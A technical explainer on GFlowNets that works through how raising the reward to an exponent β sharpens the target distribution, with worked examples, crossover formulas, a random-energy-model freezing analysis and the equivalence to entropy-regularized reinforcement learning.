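# Reward exponents and temperature conditioning in GFlowNets: when a proportional sampler becomes an optimizer

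## What a GFlowNet samples and where the exponent enters

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds objects such as molecules, DNA sequences or graphs one piece at a time. The user supplies a reward function R(x) that gives a positive number to every finished object x, and the network learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If one molecule has twice the reward of another, a well-trained GFlowNet produces it twice as often.

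*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with drug discovery in mind. A chemist needs a batch of candidate molecules for the next round of laboratory tests. Before those tests, the only guide is a proxy reward, here a learned model that predicts how tightly a molecule will bind to a target protein. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a network against a score, pushes towards the single best sequence of actions. A batch of near-copies of one molecule is risky because the proxy may be wrong about that molecule. Sampling in proportion to the reward spreads the batch over many promising regions. Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) illustrate the difference with toy bricks, where the aim is to sample from all the constructions that look like boats rather than to find the most boat-like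 one.

Most users also raise the reward to a power β, the reward exponent, before training, so that the network samples high-scoring objects more often than it would in proportion to the raw reward. With a large enough β, the network would produce only the highest-scoring objects and so act as an optimizer.

### Building a molecule from fragments

In the 2021 experiments, the network starts from an empty molecule and attaches up to eight fragments from a library of 72 building blocks, until it picks a stop action. Each partial molecule is a state, with between 100 and 2,000 possible next actions, and there are up to 10^16 states. No action removes a fragment, so a path can never return to an earlier state, and the states and the moves between them form a directed acyclic graph (one-way arrows with no cycles). The same molecule can be built in several different orders, so the graph is not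 a tree.

Suppose a network can use two fragments, A and B, at most once each. It can then build three molecules: A alone, with reward 1; B alone, with reward 3; and the joined molecule AB, with reward 4. The rewards sum to Z = 8, so the network should produce each molecule x with probability R(x)/Z, which is 1/8 for A, 3/8 for B and 4/8 for AB.

AB can be built in two orders, A first or B first. A method that treated each order as a separate object would count AB twice and produce it two thirds of the time instead of half. Bengio and colleagues proved that, in general, such a method samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of ways to build x. Large molecules can be built in far more ways than small ones, so the method would oversample them relative to their reward.

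The remedy, which gives GFlowNets their name, is to treat reward as flowing water. Z units enter at the empty molecule and run along the arrows, and R(x) units drain out at each finished molecule x. Whatever flows into a state must flow out. In the toy case, suppose two of AB's four units arrive through A and two through B. State A then carries three units, of which one drains out there and two continue to AB. State B carries five, of which three drain out and two continue to AB.

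The forward policy, P_F, is the fraction of a state's flow that follows each arrow. From the empty molecule, the network picks A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. From A, it stops with probability 1/3 and adds B with probability 2/3. From B, it stops with probability 3/5 and adds A with probability 2/5. The network therefore produces molecule AB with probability 3/8 × 2/3 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/2, as it should. The backward policy, P_B, gives the probability of each possible previous state. For AB, the previous state was A or B, with probability 1/2 each.

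On any such graph, the policy visits each state with probability equal to the state's flow divided by Z. This holds at the start, where the flow is Z. If it holds for all the parents of a state, the policy reaches that state with probability equal to its inflow divided by Z. Inflow equals flow, so it holds for that state too. The flow at a finished molecule is R(x), so the policy samples that molecule with probability R(x)/Z.

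The even split at AB was arbitrary. If all of AB's flow had gone through A, the probability of picking A first would have been 5/8, but the three finished molecules would still have had probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8. Many forward policies can therefore produce the same target distribution, and fixing P_B selects one of them.

### The trajectory balance equation

With 10^16 states nobody can work out the flows by hand, and the network has to learn them from sampled paths. The most common training loss for this is trajectory balance, which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, derived from the following condition. For every path s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ = x from the empty object to a finished one,

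Z × P_F(s₁|s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ|sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀|s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁|sₙ)

The left side is the amount of water the forward policy sends down this path. It is the total amount of water, Z, times the probability that the network takes exactly this path, which is the product of the P_F terms. The right side estimates the same quantity from the other end of the path. It is R(x), the amount that must drain out at x, times the fraction of that amount that came by this path, which is the product of the P_B terms. For the path through A to AB, the left side is 8 × 3/8 × 2/3 = 2 and the right side is 4 × 1/2 = 2.

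The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side. If the network added B to A with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, the left side would drop to 1, the loss on that path would be about 0.48, and training would adjust the probabilities and the estimate of Z to make the two sides equal. The network learns Z along with the probabilities instead of adding up the rewards of all objects. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero on every path, the forward policy samples exactly in proportion to the reward. On a space of realistic size, the loss does not reach zero on every path, so a trained GFlowNet only approximates its target.

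### Why users raise the reward to a power

Raising the reward R(x) to an exponent β changes the target distribution to p(x) ∝ R(x)^β and leaves the other terms in the trajectory balance equation unchanged. The loss uses the logarithm of the reward, so β multiplies log R(x). At β = 1, the network is a proportional sampler, which draws objects in proportion to the original reward.

When good objects are rare and passable ones are plentiful, a proportional sampler often draws the passable ones. *QGFN* (2024), a paper on making GFlowNets greedier, gives an example with two doors. The left door leads to 100 more doors, each with a reward of 1 behind it, and the right door leads to a single door with a reward of 100. Both sides total 100, so a GFlowNet goes left half the time, even though each reward there is a hundredth of the one on the right. Flow measures the total reward in a direction, which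 can be the same for one excellent object as for many poor ones. *QGFN* also considers a chemical search space with perhaps a million molecules at reward 0.9 and a dozen at reward 1. The million total 900,000 and the dozen total 12, so a proportional sampler would find one of the dozen about once in 75,000 draws.

The problem is worse for variable-length objects. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a sampler that has just completed the best possible sequence and must either stop or continue. The odds of stopping equal the reward of that sequence divided by the summed reward of every longer sequence that begins with it. With a four-letter alphabet and room for ten more letters, there are about 1.4 million longer sequences. Even if each had only a thousandth of the best reward, their rewards would add up to about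 1,400 times the best reward, and the sampler would nearly always continue.

Under real reward functions, mediocre objects far outnumber the best ones. Of the 300,000 molecules on which Bengio and colleagues trained their proxy, only 233 scored above 8, where the top score was 10, even though a fifth of the dataset came from earlier reinforcement learning runs that had found somewhat better molecules than random building does. Raising the reward to a power above 1 reduces the combined weight of the mediocre molecules relative to the best ones. *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) compared several exponents for a GFlowNet variant that designs RNA sequences, and β = 1 did markedly worse than the higher values. On one of the tasks, however, β = 20 gave a higher average reward than β = 10 but was unstable, and β = 10 did best overall.

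### The exponents in the first papers

The 2021 paper used more than one exponent. For a check that the method behaves as the theory predicts, Bengio and colleagues trained one network on R(x) and another on R(x)^4, and the second produced visibly higher-scoring molecules. The list of settings for the molecule experiments gives β = 10, with the reward first divided by 8. (The division has no effect on the target, since a constant factor cancels out of R(x)/Z. It only keeps the numbers in a convenient range.)

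The paper uses an exponent to control how "selective" the generator is, meaning whether it draws only from around the highest peaks of the reward or explores more widely. An appendix describes β as a way to make those peaks more or less pronounced. The paper doesn't explain the choice of 10. With that setting, the molecule generator that first showed how diverse GFlowNet samples could be was already some way from sampling in proportion to the reward. Diversity and a high exponent can evidently coexist, at least at that value and on that reward.

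In *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022) used a reward exponent of β = 3 on all three of their tasks, which were to design antimicrobial peptides, short DNA sequences that bind a human protein, and fluorescent proteins. They list the value in a table of settings without justifying it, but they argue at length for diversity. A drug programme might screen a million candidates by computer, a thousand in the test tube and ten in mice before one reaches human trials, and the early screens are imperfect. When a candidate fails at a later stage, similar candidates tend to fail too, so a batch should cover as many distinct high-scoring regions as possible. An exponent above 1 works against this by favouring the candidates that the imperfect screen scores highest, so β = 3 is an unstated compromise between diversity and high scores.

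Later work often reused exponents from earlier papers. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) set β to 3, 5, 3 and 6 on four biological and chemical benchmarks, following a 2023 paper. *QGFN* describes the usual exponent as far greater than 1, used to avoid drawing too many samples from low-reward regions. By then, sharpening the target was normal practice, and researchers tuned the exponent for each task.

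### High exponent, low temperature

Many papers describe this setting in terms from physics. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) defines the energy of an object as −log R(x), so a high reward means a low energy. Raising the reward to the power β multiplies the energy by β. This is equivalent to dividing the energy by a temperature of 1/β, so β is also called the inverse temperature. The target is flatter at high temperatures (low β) and becomes more sharply peaked as the temperature falls, just as a cooling physical system settles into its lowest-energy states.

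Papers sometimes reverse the relation between temperature and β. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, study networks that take β as an input, so one network can sample from R(x)^β for many values of β. They define the target correctly and equate low temperatures with high β, but in the introduction they also attribute a peakier reward to "a higher temperature", which reverses their own definition. Readers therefore need to check the formula to see whether raising the temperature sharpens or flattens the target. Temperature can also apply to the policy used in training. Whitammer and colleagues draw training paths from a higher-temperature version of the forward policy, which makes individual steps more random to aid exploration and leaves the target unchanged.

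An exponent's effect depends on the reward it is applied to, so the same exponent can also produce different sharpness in two papers. Some papers use a score directly as the reward, while others, including the 2025 paper on sequences above, use the exponential of the score. Take two molecules that score 10 and 9. At β = 1, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the other under the exponential form, but only 1.1 times as likely under the direct form. The direct form needs a β of about 9.5 to reach the same ratio.

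### Two questions about the setting

The reward can score theories as well as molecules. *GFlowNet Foundations* points out that if a theory's reward is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory, a GFlowNet samples theories from the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each theory given the data. Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" relies on this kind of inference. An exponent can sharpen the posterior just as it can sharpen a distribution over molecules.

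The exponent β raises two questions for safety. The first is how large β can get before a sampler starts to fail as optimizers do, for example by favoring objects that score well only because the proxy overrates them. A proportional sampler produces such objects occasionally, but in the argmax limit, as β goes to infinity, a sampler produces only the highest-scoring objects, including any that the proxy overrates. The second question is who chooses β. In the papers of 2021 and 2022, researchers fixed it before training, while a network that takes β as an input leaves the choice to whoever runs it. Writers on AI safety have rarely addressed the exponent by name, so much of the answer has to come from the mathematics and from experiments run for other reasons.

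## How the target distribution changes as the exponent rises

A GFlowNet with reward exponent β has the target distribution p_β(x) = R(x)^β / Z_β, where Z_β is the sum of R(x)^β over all N objects the network could build. Training often falls short of this target when β is high. If a network did reach it, the formula alone would determine how concentrated the samples are and at what exponent the best objects make up most of them.

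### From uniform sampling to the argmax limit

At β = 0, every R(x)^β equals 1, so the network would produce all N objects equally often. At β = 1, it samples them in proportion to their rewards. As β approaches infinity, the objects tied for the highest reward split the probability evenly. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) derives these limits for a model of decision-makers who can't examine every option. The model uses the same formula, with a utility in place of log R(x). A negative exponent would favor the objects with the lowest rewards.

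The odds between any two objects are (R₁/R₂)^β. The sum Z_β cancels, so the odds don't depend on what else the network could build. A molecule with reward 1 is about 1.1 times as likely as one with reward 0.9 at β = 1, 2.9 times as likely at β = 10, 194 times at β = 50 and 1.4 billion times at β = 200.

Those are odds between single molecules. In the *QGFN* example, a dozen molecules with reward 1 compete against a million with reward 0.9, and the chance of drawing one of the dozen is

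12 / (12 + 1,000,000 × 0.9^β)

| β | Chance of a top molecule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0012% | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.0013% | 0.9000 |
| 32 | 0.035% | 0.9000 |
| 50 | 0.23% | 0.9002 |
| 100 | 31% | 0.931 |
| 107.5 | 50% | 0.950 |
| 150 | 98.9% | 0.999 |
| 200 | 99.99% | 1.000 |

The table includes β = 32 because *QGFN* used that exponent on both of its molecule-design tasks. With this imaginary reward, that exponent would produce a top molecule about once in 2,900 draws. Raising β from 0 to 50 would barely change the average reward. Nearly all of the change comes at higher exponents, and the chance of drawing a top molecule passes 10% at about β = 87 and 90% at about β = 128.

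### The crossover formula

The two groups have equal shares when their total weights match. For N_high objects with reward R_high and N_low objects with reward R_low, this means

N_high × R_high^β = N_low × R_low^β

Taking logarithms (natural ones throughout) and solving for β gives the crossover,

β = ln(N_low/N_high) / ln(R_high/R_low)

In the example, the numerator is ln(83,333), or about 11.33, and the denominator is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1054, so the crossover is at about β = 107.5. For the two doors, the numerator and denominator are both ln(100), so the crossover is at β = 1, which is why a proportional sampler splits evenly between them.

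The crossover exponent depends on the counts only through their logarithm. If the million mediocre molecules became a trillion, the crossover would slightly more than double, from 107.5 to about 239. It is more sensitive to the rewards. Raising the mediocre molecules' reward from 0.9 to 0.95 would halve the reward gap and double the crossover to about 221, nearly the same effect as multiplying their number by a million.

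The reward ratio also determines how abruptly the distribution changes. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of sampling from the top group by R_high/R_low, so in the example the odds grow tenfold for every 22 units of β. This rate is the same whether there are a million molecules outside the top dozen or a trillion.

Separating near-ties takes a much larger exponent. Suppose one of the dozen has a reward of 1.001 and the others have 1. At β = 200 the twelve still have nearly equal shares, and the slightly better one gets 10% of the samples. It would get half only near β = 2,400, and 93% at β = 5,000, an exponent that Kim and colleagues used to test how stable their networks were. A 0.1% difference in the score would then decide almost every sample, and few learned scores are that accurate.

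### The exponent as an exchange rate

The same distribution is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how widely a distribution spreads. It is 0 when one object has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all N objects are equally likely. Of all possible distributions over the objects, p_β is the one that maximises

β × E[log R] + H(p)

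where E[log R] is the average log reward of the samples. The proof is short. For any distribution p, this quantity equals log Z_β minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to p_β, a measure of how far two distributions differ that is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. Since log Z_β does not depend on p, the quantity is largest when p equals p_β. *SkillFlow* (2026), a paper on orchestrating AI agents, states the result in GFlowNet notation.

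In the molecule example, the crossover follows from this sum. Spreading evenly over the million molecules gives an entropy of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, but lowers the log-reward term by 0.105 × β. Spreading evenly over the dozen gives an entropy of only ln(12), or 2.5, but doesn't lower the log-reward term. The million give the larger sum until 0.105 × β reaches 11.3, the difference in entropy, which again happens at β = 107.5.

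*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes the inverse temperature as an exchange rate between utility and information. In GFlowNet terms, β is how much entropy the sampler gives up for one more unit of log reward. The mathematics does not determine what this rate should be. *The geometry of moral decision making* (Friedrich, 2025) applies the same equations to legal restrictions on constitutional rights and leaves β for a legislature or court to determine.

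Rejection sampling shows how much random search each value of β requires. It picks a molecule uniformly at random, keeps it with probability (R/R_max)^β, and otherwise discards it and picks again. The molecules it keeps follow p_β exactly. The formula in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* for the average number of picks gives 1.1 for the example at β = 1, 194 at β = 50 and about 41,700 at the crossover. In the argmax limit it gives about 83,300, the average number of random picks needed to land on one of the dozen. Sampling at a high exponent is therefore equivalent to a long random search, but a trained GFlowNet generates its sample in a single pass because the search took place during training.

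### How quickly the samples improve

The average log reward changes with β at a rate that depends only on how varied the samples are:

dE[log R]/dβ = Var(log R)

Raising β never lowers the average log reward of a perfectly trained sampler. Friedrich proves this for a general utility and prior distribution, which give the GFlowNet target when the utility is log R and the prior is uniform. The proof differentiates log Z_β twice. The first derivative is the average log reward under p_β, and the second is the variance of the log reward. A variance can't be negative, so the average can't fall as β rises, and it stops rising only when all the samples have the same reward.

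This accounts for the flat start in the table. At β = 1 almost every sample has reward 0.9, so the log reward has very little variance and raising β barely changes its average. The variance is greatest at the crossover, where half the samples come from each group. A small increase in β there raises the average log reward about 19,000 times as much as the same increase at β = 1. The effect of a small trial increase can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

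A companion identity gives the distance from uniform sampling:

dKL(p_β, uniform)/dβ = β × Var(log R)

The KL divergence from the uniform distribution is ln N minus the entropy, so it measures the entropy lost relative to uniform sampling. In the example it is 0.01 at β = 50 and 5.0 at the crossover. It cannot exceed 11.3, its value when all the probability is on the dozen best objects. With a single best object, the limit would be ln N. Friedrich also shows that each possible divergence corresponds to exactly one β, and that p_β has the highest average utility of all distributions within that divergence of the prior. Choosing an exponent is therefore equivalent to limiting the divergence from uniform and maximizing the average log reward within that limit.

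For a single object, differentiating log p_β(x) gives

d log p_β(x)/dβ = log R(x) − E[log R]

As β rises, an object gains probability as long as its log reward is above the current average. The average also rises and eventually exceeds the log reward of every object except the best, so all the others end up losing probability. Objects with middling rewards first become more common and then less common. *QGFN* and *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* both attribute the loss of diversity at high exponents partly to the neglect of these middle-reward regions.

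### More than two levels of reward

Adding a third group of molecules shows this rise and fall. Suppose the search space also contains a trillion molecules with reward 0.5. A proportional sampler would then draw nearly all its samples from the trillion, and only about two samples in a million would have reward 0.9. By the crossover formula, the most-sampled group changes from the trillion to the million at β = 23.5, and from the million to the dozen at β = 107.5, as before. Between those exponents, most samples have reward 0.9.

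The exponent at each crossover equals the fall in the logarithm of the number of molecules divided by the rise in log reward. From reward 0.5 to reward 0.9, log reward rises by 0.59 and the log-count falls by 13.8, which gives a ratio of 23.5. From 0.9 to 1 the ratio is 107.5. When there are many closely spaced levels, the samples concentrate near the level where this ratio equals β. Below that level, moving to a higher reward increases the reward term by more than it reduces the log-count, and above it the reduction is larger. *Revisiting classical and quantum disordered systems* (2019) identifies the log-count of states at a given energy with the microcanonical entropy in physics.

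A group supplies most of the samples at some exponent only if the log-count falls more and more steeply as the reward rises. If there were just 100 molecules at 0.9 instead of a million, they would never supply most of the samples. The samples would jump from mostly reward 0.5 to mostly reward 1 at β = 36. The 0.9 group would be skipped in this way if it had fewer than about 550 molecules.

As the exponent rises, whether probability moves to objects with middling rewards or skips them on its way to the highest depends on how many objects there are at each level of reward. For a space too large to enumerate, nobody knows these counts in advance.

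### The freezing point

Physicists have solved one case with many reward levels exactly. Suppose the log rewards of N objects are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If u is the log reward measured from the mean, the log-count at u is about ln N − u²/(2σ²), which falls by u/σ² per unit of u. The samples concentrate where this rate equals β, at u = βσ². Each extra unit of β therefore raises the typical log reward by σ² without changing the spread of the samples.

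The number of objects that share the probability shrinks much faster. With a constant variance of σ², the second identity above gives a KL divergence of β²σ²/2. The entropy is then that of an even spread over N × exp(−β²σ²/2) objects, which serves as an effective number of objects in play. For a trillion objects and σ = 1, this number is about 600 billion at β = 1 and 11 billion at β = 3. It drops to 3.7 million at β = 5, to 15,000 at β = 6 and to 23 at β = 7. It reaches 1 at

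β_c = √(2 ln N) / σ

which is about 7.4. The samples have then reached the top of the reward distribution, where only a few objects are left.

This is the freezing point of the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980. *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) calls the model an extreme simplification of a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms interact in a disordered way. The model's lowest-energy state, or ground state, corresponds to the object with the highest reward. *Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach* (Derrida and Mottishaw, 2014) gives the critical temperature in different units, but converting them yields the same formula.

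Past the freezing point, the states closest to the ground state dominate Z_β. One measure of this is the chance that two independent draws give the same object. In an infinitely large system, this chance is zero before freezing. After freezing, Derrida and Mottishaw give its average over random sets of energies as 1 − β_c/β, which is 50% at twice the freezing exponent and 90% at ten times. For any one set of energies, the chance depends on the gaps between the best few objects, so it varies a good deal from set to set.

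The correction for having a trillion objects instead of infinitely many is small. The leading term in Derrida and Mottishaw's formula raises the chance of a coincidence at twice the freezing exponent from 50% to between 52% and 53%. The transition is gradual in a finite space, as the effective numbers for β = 5, 6 and 7 suggest.

Raising β beyond this point gains little. According to *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model*, the entropy per unit of system size falls to zero at the transition and stays there throughout the frozen phase. In GFlowNet terms, the samples already have nearly the highest reward available, and a higher β only shifts probability among the few top candidates. The sampler is effectively an optimizer at a finite exponent, which can be fairly small.

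The size of the search space has little effect on the exponent at which the distribution freezes. *QGFN* gives about 10^12 possible objects for one of its molecule tasks and about 10^100 for the other. With σ = 1, the distribution would freeze at β = 7.4 in the smaller space and β = 21 in the larger one, so 88 extra orders of magnitude would raise the exponent less than threefold.

The spread of the rewards matters much more. The paper used β = 32 on both tasks. If the model held, a perfectly trained network would be frozen at that β on the smaller space whenever σ exceeded 0.23, which means a molecule one standard deviation above the mean would need a reward only about 26% higher than a typical one. On the larger space, the threshold would be σ = 0.67. These thresholds are inferred from the formula, and real rewards break its assumptions in at least two ways. First, similar molecules tend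 to have similar scores, so the few objects still being sampled may well be variants of a single design, which would make the loss of diversity worse than their number suggests. Second, rewards with an upper limit have a different tail from a normal distribution. If many objects tie at the limit, as the dozen do in the molecule example, the sampler never narrows to one of them.

### Why the exponent means nothing without the reward's scale

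In the formulas above, β always multiplies a difference in log reward or a spread of log rewards, so its effect depends on the reward. The table below shows the crossover between the million and the dozen after some simple changes to the reward.

| Reward used for training | Values for the two groups | Crossover β |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.9 and 1 | 107.5 |
| 100 × R | 90 and 100 | 107.5 |
| R + 1 | 1.9 and 2 | 221 |
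| R − 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 16 |
| R⁴ | 0.656 and 1 | 27 |
| exp(R) | 2.46 and 2.72 | 113 |
| exp(100 × R) | e⁹⁰ and e¹⁰⁰ | 1.1 |

Multiplying every reward by the same constant leaves the target distribution unchanged at any exponent, but adding a constant changes the ratios between rewards and so moves the crossover. Researchers sometimes add a small positive number to keep every reward above zero, or subtract a baseline to spread the scores out. Either change alters the sharpness of the target at a fixed β.

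When the reward is the exponential of a score, adding a constant to the score multiplies every reward by the same factor and leaves the target distribution unchanged. Multiplying the score by 100, even just to report it as a percentage, sharpens the target as much as multiplying β by 100 would.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* states that its decision-makers' choices stay the same if the inverse temperature is multiplied by some factor and the differences in utility are divided by the same factor. Two research groups could therefore report exponents of 8 and 32 but train on the same target, if the second group defined its reward as the fourth root of the first group's.

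The effect of an exponent depends on how the reward is scaled, as two kinds of task in *QGFN* show. *QGFN* uses β = 3 on a task that asks for 120-bit strings close to any of 60 reference strings. The reward there is already an exponential, exp(1 − d/120), where d is the distance to the nearest reference. Log rewards therefore lie between 0 and 1, and a perfect string is at most e³, or about 20, times as likely as the worst one. On the molecule tasks, the reward is a direct score and β is 32, about eleven times as large, so doubling the reward makes a molecule 2³², or about 4 billion, times as likely.

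Notation can also mislead. In *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), β is a temperature that divides the reward, so smaller values make the distribution sharper. With scores between 0 and 1, the paper's example of β = 0.005 gives weights as large as e²⁰⁰, which is equivalent to raising the exponential of the score to the power of 200.

One remedy is to standardise the scores first. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training image generators and robot controllers, rescales the rewards within each group of sampled attempts to remove offsets and reduce the effect of the evaluator's scale. It then gives each attempt a target probability proportional to exp(β × standardised reward). If the rescaling sets the standard deviation to 1, β applies per standard deviation of reward, so the same value can be used with different evaluators. But when all the attempts in a group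 are about equally good, dividing by the very small standard deviation makes trivial differences as large as important ones, and a large β then concentrates the probability on attempts that scored only slightly higher.

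## The same policy seen as reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus

The target distribution at exponent β maximises β × E[log R] + H(p), which is β times the average log reward plus the entropy of the samples. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus trains policies on almost the same sum, and since 2023 several papers have shown that a GFlowNet with a fixed backward policy solves a problem of this kind. In that problem, β is the inverse of the weight on entropy.

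In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Randomness brings no benefit, so the best policy can take the same action whenever it reaches a given state. Entropy-regularized (or soft) reinforcement learning adds a bonus at each step, equal to a coefficient λ times the entropy of the policy's choice there. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) treats λ as a temperature that sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

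The best policy under this scheme picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), summed over the actions available there. As λ falls to zero, this expression approaches the largest Q, and the policy becomes an ordinary reward maximizer.

### Why several paths to one object cause a bias

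The obvious way to express a GFlowNet in these terms is to set λ = 1 and give a reward of log R(x) for finishing object x and zero for every earlier step. The best policy then follows each path to x with probability proportional to R(x), the exponential of the path's total reward. If every object has exactly one path, objects are sampled in proportion to R(x), as intended. Otherwise, an object with n(x) paths is sampled in proportion to n(x)R(x), which is the bias that Bengio and colleagues found in 2021 and that oversampled molecule AB in the toy example.

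The bias comes from the entropy bonus. *Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) proves that the bonuses at each step add up to the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole paths. That entropy combines uncertainty about which object the policy builds with uncertainty about how it builds it. An object that can be built in many orders adds more of the second kind, so the policy produces it too often.

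One of their test problems is a 64-by-64 grid, where the policy starts in one corner and can move one square along either axis or stop. About 6 × 10³⁶ paths lead to the opposite corner. Both corners have a reward of 0.6, but the uncorrected policy would stop at the far corner about 6 × 10³⁶ times as often as at the near one.

The bias disappears if every object has the same number of paths. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of filling in n variables in any order. Each finished object then has n! paths, and this common factor cancels out of the probabilities.

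### A reward for each step

In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) remove the bias in the general case by attaching a reward to every construction step. A step from state s to state s′ has a reward of log P_B(s|s′), finishing x has a reward of log R(x), and λ is 1. They prove that for any fixed P_B, the best policy for this problem is the GFlowNet's forward policy. The reward for a step is zero if s′ has only one possible predecessor, because P_B is then 1, and −log 2 if s′ has two equally likely predecessors.

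In the toy molecule example, stopping at state A is worth log 1, and adding B is worth log ½ + log 4 = log 2. The value of state A is therefore log(1 + 2) = log 3, and the policy adds B with probability 2/3. Stopping at state B is worth log 3, and adding A is worth log 2, so the value of state B is log(3 + 2) = log 5. The value of the empty molecule is log(3 + 5) = log 8. The flows through these states were 3, 5 and 8. By the theorem, the value of a state is always the logarithm of its flow.

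On average, the step rewards cancel the unwanted part of the entropy bonus, which comes from uncertainty about how each object was built. The cancellation is exact if the policy divides its probability among the paths to each object as P_B prescribes. For a given distribution p over finished objects, any other division lowers the sum of the step rewards and the entropy bonus. Exact cancellation leaves E[log R] + H(p), which the target distribution maximises at β = 1.

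Tiapkin and colleagues also show that the total value of any policy, even a partly trained one, is log Z minus the KL divergence between its distribution over paths and the correct one. A policy whose value is close to the maximum must therefore sample objects in nearly the right proportions.

Deleu and colleagues generalise the result by showing that only the total correction along a path matters, so it can be spread over the steps in any way. Mohammadpour and colleagues apply it all at the end, by subtracting log n(x) from the final reward. This is equivalent to setting P_B(s|s′) = n(s)/n(s′), which makes all paths to an object equally likely. They call this a maximum-entropy GFlowNet because it has the highest possible path entropy for its target. In their smallest example, three paths lead to a single object. A backward policy that splits evenly at each state gives the paths probabilities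 of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while theirs gives each path 1/3.

The equivalence extends to the training losses. Deleu and colleagues prove that the trajectory balance loss is the same, up to a constant factor, as the loss used in path consistency learning, an existing method from soft reinforcement learning. When they trained both on six datasets of evolutionary trees, the correlation between a tree's log-probability and its score differed between the two by at most 0.04. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) concludes that any entropy-regularized algorithm can train a GFlowNet, as long as P_B is fixed.

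These results also change how the first comparisons between GFlowNets and reinforcement learning should be read. According to Tiapkin and colleagues, the 2021 experiments ran one soft algorithm with an entropy coefficient below 1 and another with a coefficient that adapted during training, and neither had step rewards. Both were therefore trained toward a different distribution from the GFlowNet's. When Tiapkin and colleagues ran the 2021 molecule task with the corrected rewards, at exponents of 4, 8, 10 and 16, a soft algorithm matched the target distribution more closely than trajectory balance did.

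### The exponent as an inverse entropy coefficient

Replacing R(x) with R(x)^β changes the final reward from log R(x) to β log R(x). The step rewards and the entropy coefficient stay as they were, so the best policy maximises

E[β log R(x) + Σ log P_B + Σ H]

where the sums run over the steps of a path and H is the entropy of the policy's choice at each step. Dividing the whole expression by β doesn't change which policy is best, so the same policy also maximises

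E[log R(x) + (1/β) Σ log P_B + (1/β) Σ H]

The final reward is log R(x) again, and the entropy coefficient λ is now 1/β. A GFlowNet with an exponent of 10 solves a soft reinforcement learning problem with λ = 0.1, and an exponent of 32 gives λ ≈ 0.031. As β grows, the entropy and P_B terms shrink towards zero, leaving only the expected log reward. A policy that maximizes this produces only objects with the highest reward. If several objects tie for the highest reward, an ordinary reward maximizer can produce just one of them, while the GFlowNet samples them all with equal probability in the limit.

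The coefficient also sets how much variety counts relative to reward. At β = 1, doubling the number of equally good objects reachable through an action raises that action's probability as much as doubling their reward would. At β = 32, it has only the effect of a 2.2% increase in reward.

The step rewards have to shrink along with the entropy coefficient. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that lowering λ alone has the same effect as raising both the reward and the P_B terms to the power 1/λ, which biases the policy. In the toy example with β = 2, the correct weights are 1 for A, 9 for B and 16 for AB, so AB should make up 62% of the samples. With λ = ½ and unscaled step rewards, each of AB's two paths has a weight of 16 × ¼ = 4, which gives AB a total weight of 8. AB then makes up only 44% of the samples and B makes up half. At β = 10, B would make up 97%. As β grows, the policy with unscaled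 step rewards concentrates on the object with the highest product of R(x) and the probability of its most likely backward path. That product is 2 for AB and 3 for B, so the policy would converge to B even though AB has the higher reward.

Leaving out the step rewards causes a different error, which shrinks as β rises but can persist at the exponents people use. The 6 × 10³⁶ paths to the far corner of the grid add 84.7/β to its effective log reward. The highest reward on the grid is only 26 times the lowest, but at β = 10 the policy would sample that corner as if its reward were about 4,800 times higher, and at β = 32 about 14 times higher.

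### Sharpening the reward and sharpening each step

One can also make a trained policy less random directly, by raising the probabilities at each step to a power and rescaling them to add up to 1, as a low sampling temperature does in a language model. This takes little compute, but it can have the opposite effect from a higher reward exponent, so it is not a reliable substitute for one.

The two doors from *QGFN*, with 100 rewards of 1 on the left and one reward of 100 on the right, show why. Squaring the rewards leaves the left total at 100 but raises the right to 10,000, so a proportional sampler then goes right 99% of the time. Squaring the original sampler's step probabilities of ½ and ½ gives ¼ and ¼, which rescale to ½ and ½, and any other exponent on the steps gives the same result.

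Sharpening the steps makes matters worse if the doors on the left are worth 2 each, because the left side then totals 200 and the proportional sampler already goes left 67% of the time.

| Share of samples that go left | Left doors worth 1 | Left doors worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampler | 50% | 67% |
| Step probabilities squared | 50% | 80% |
| Rewards squared | 1% | 4% |

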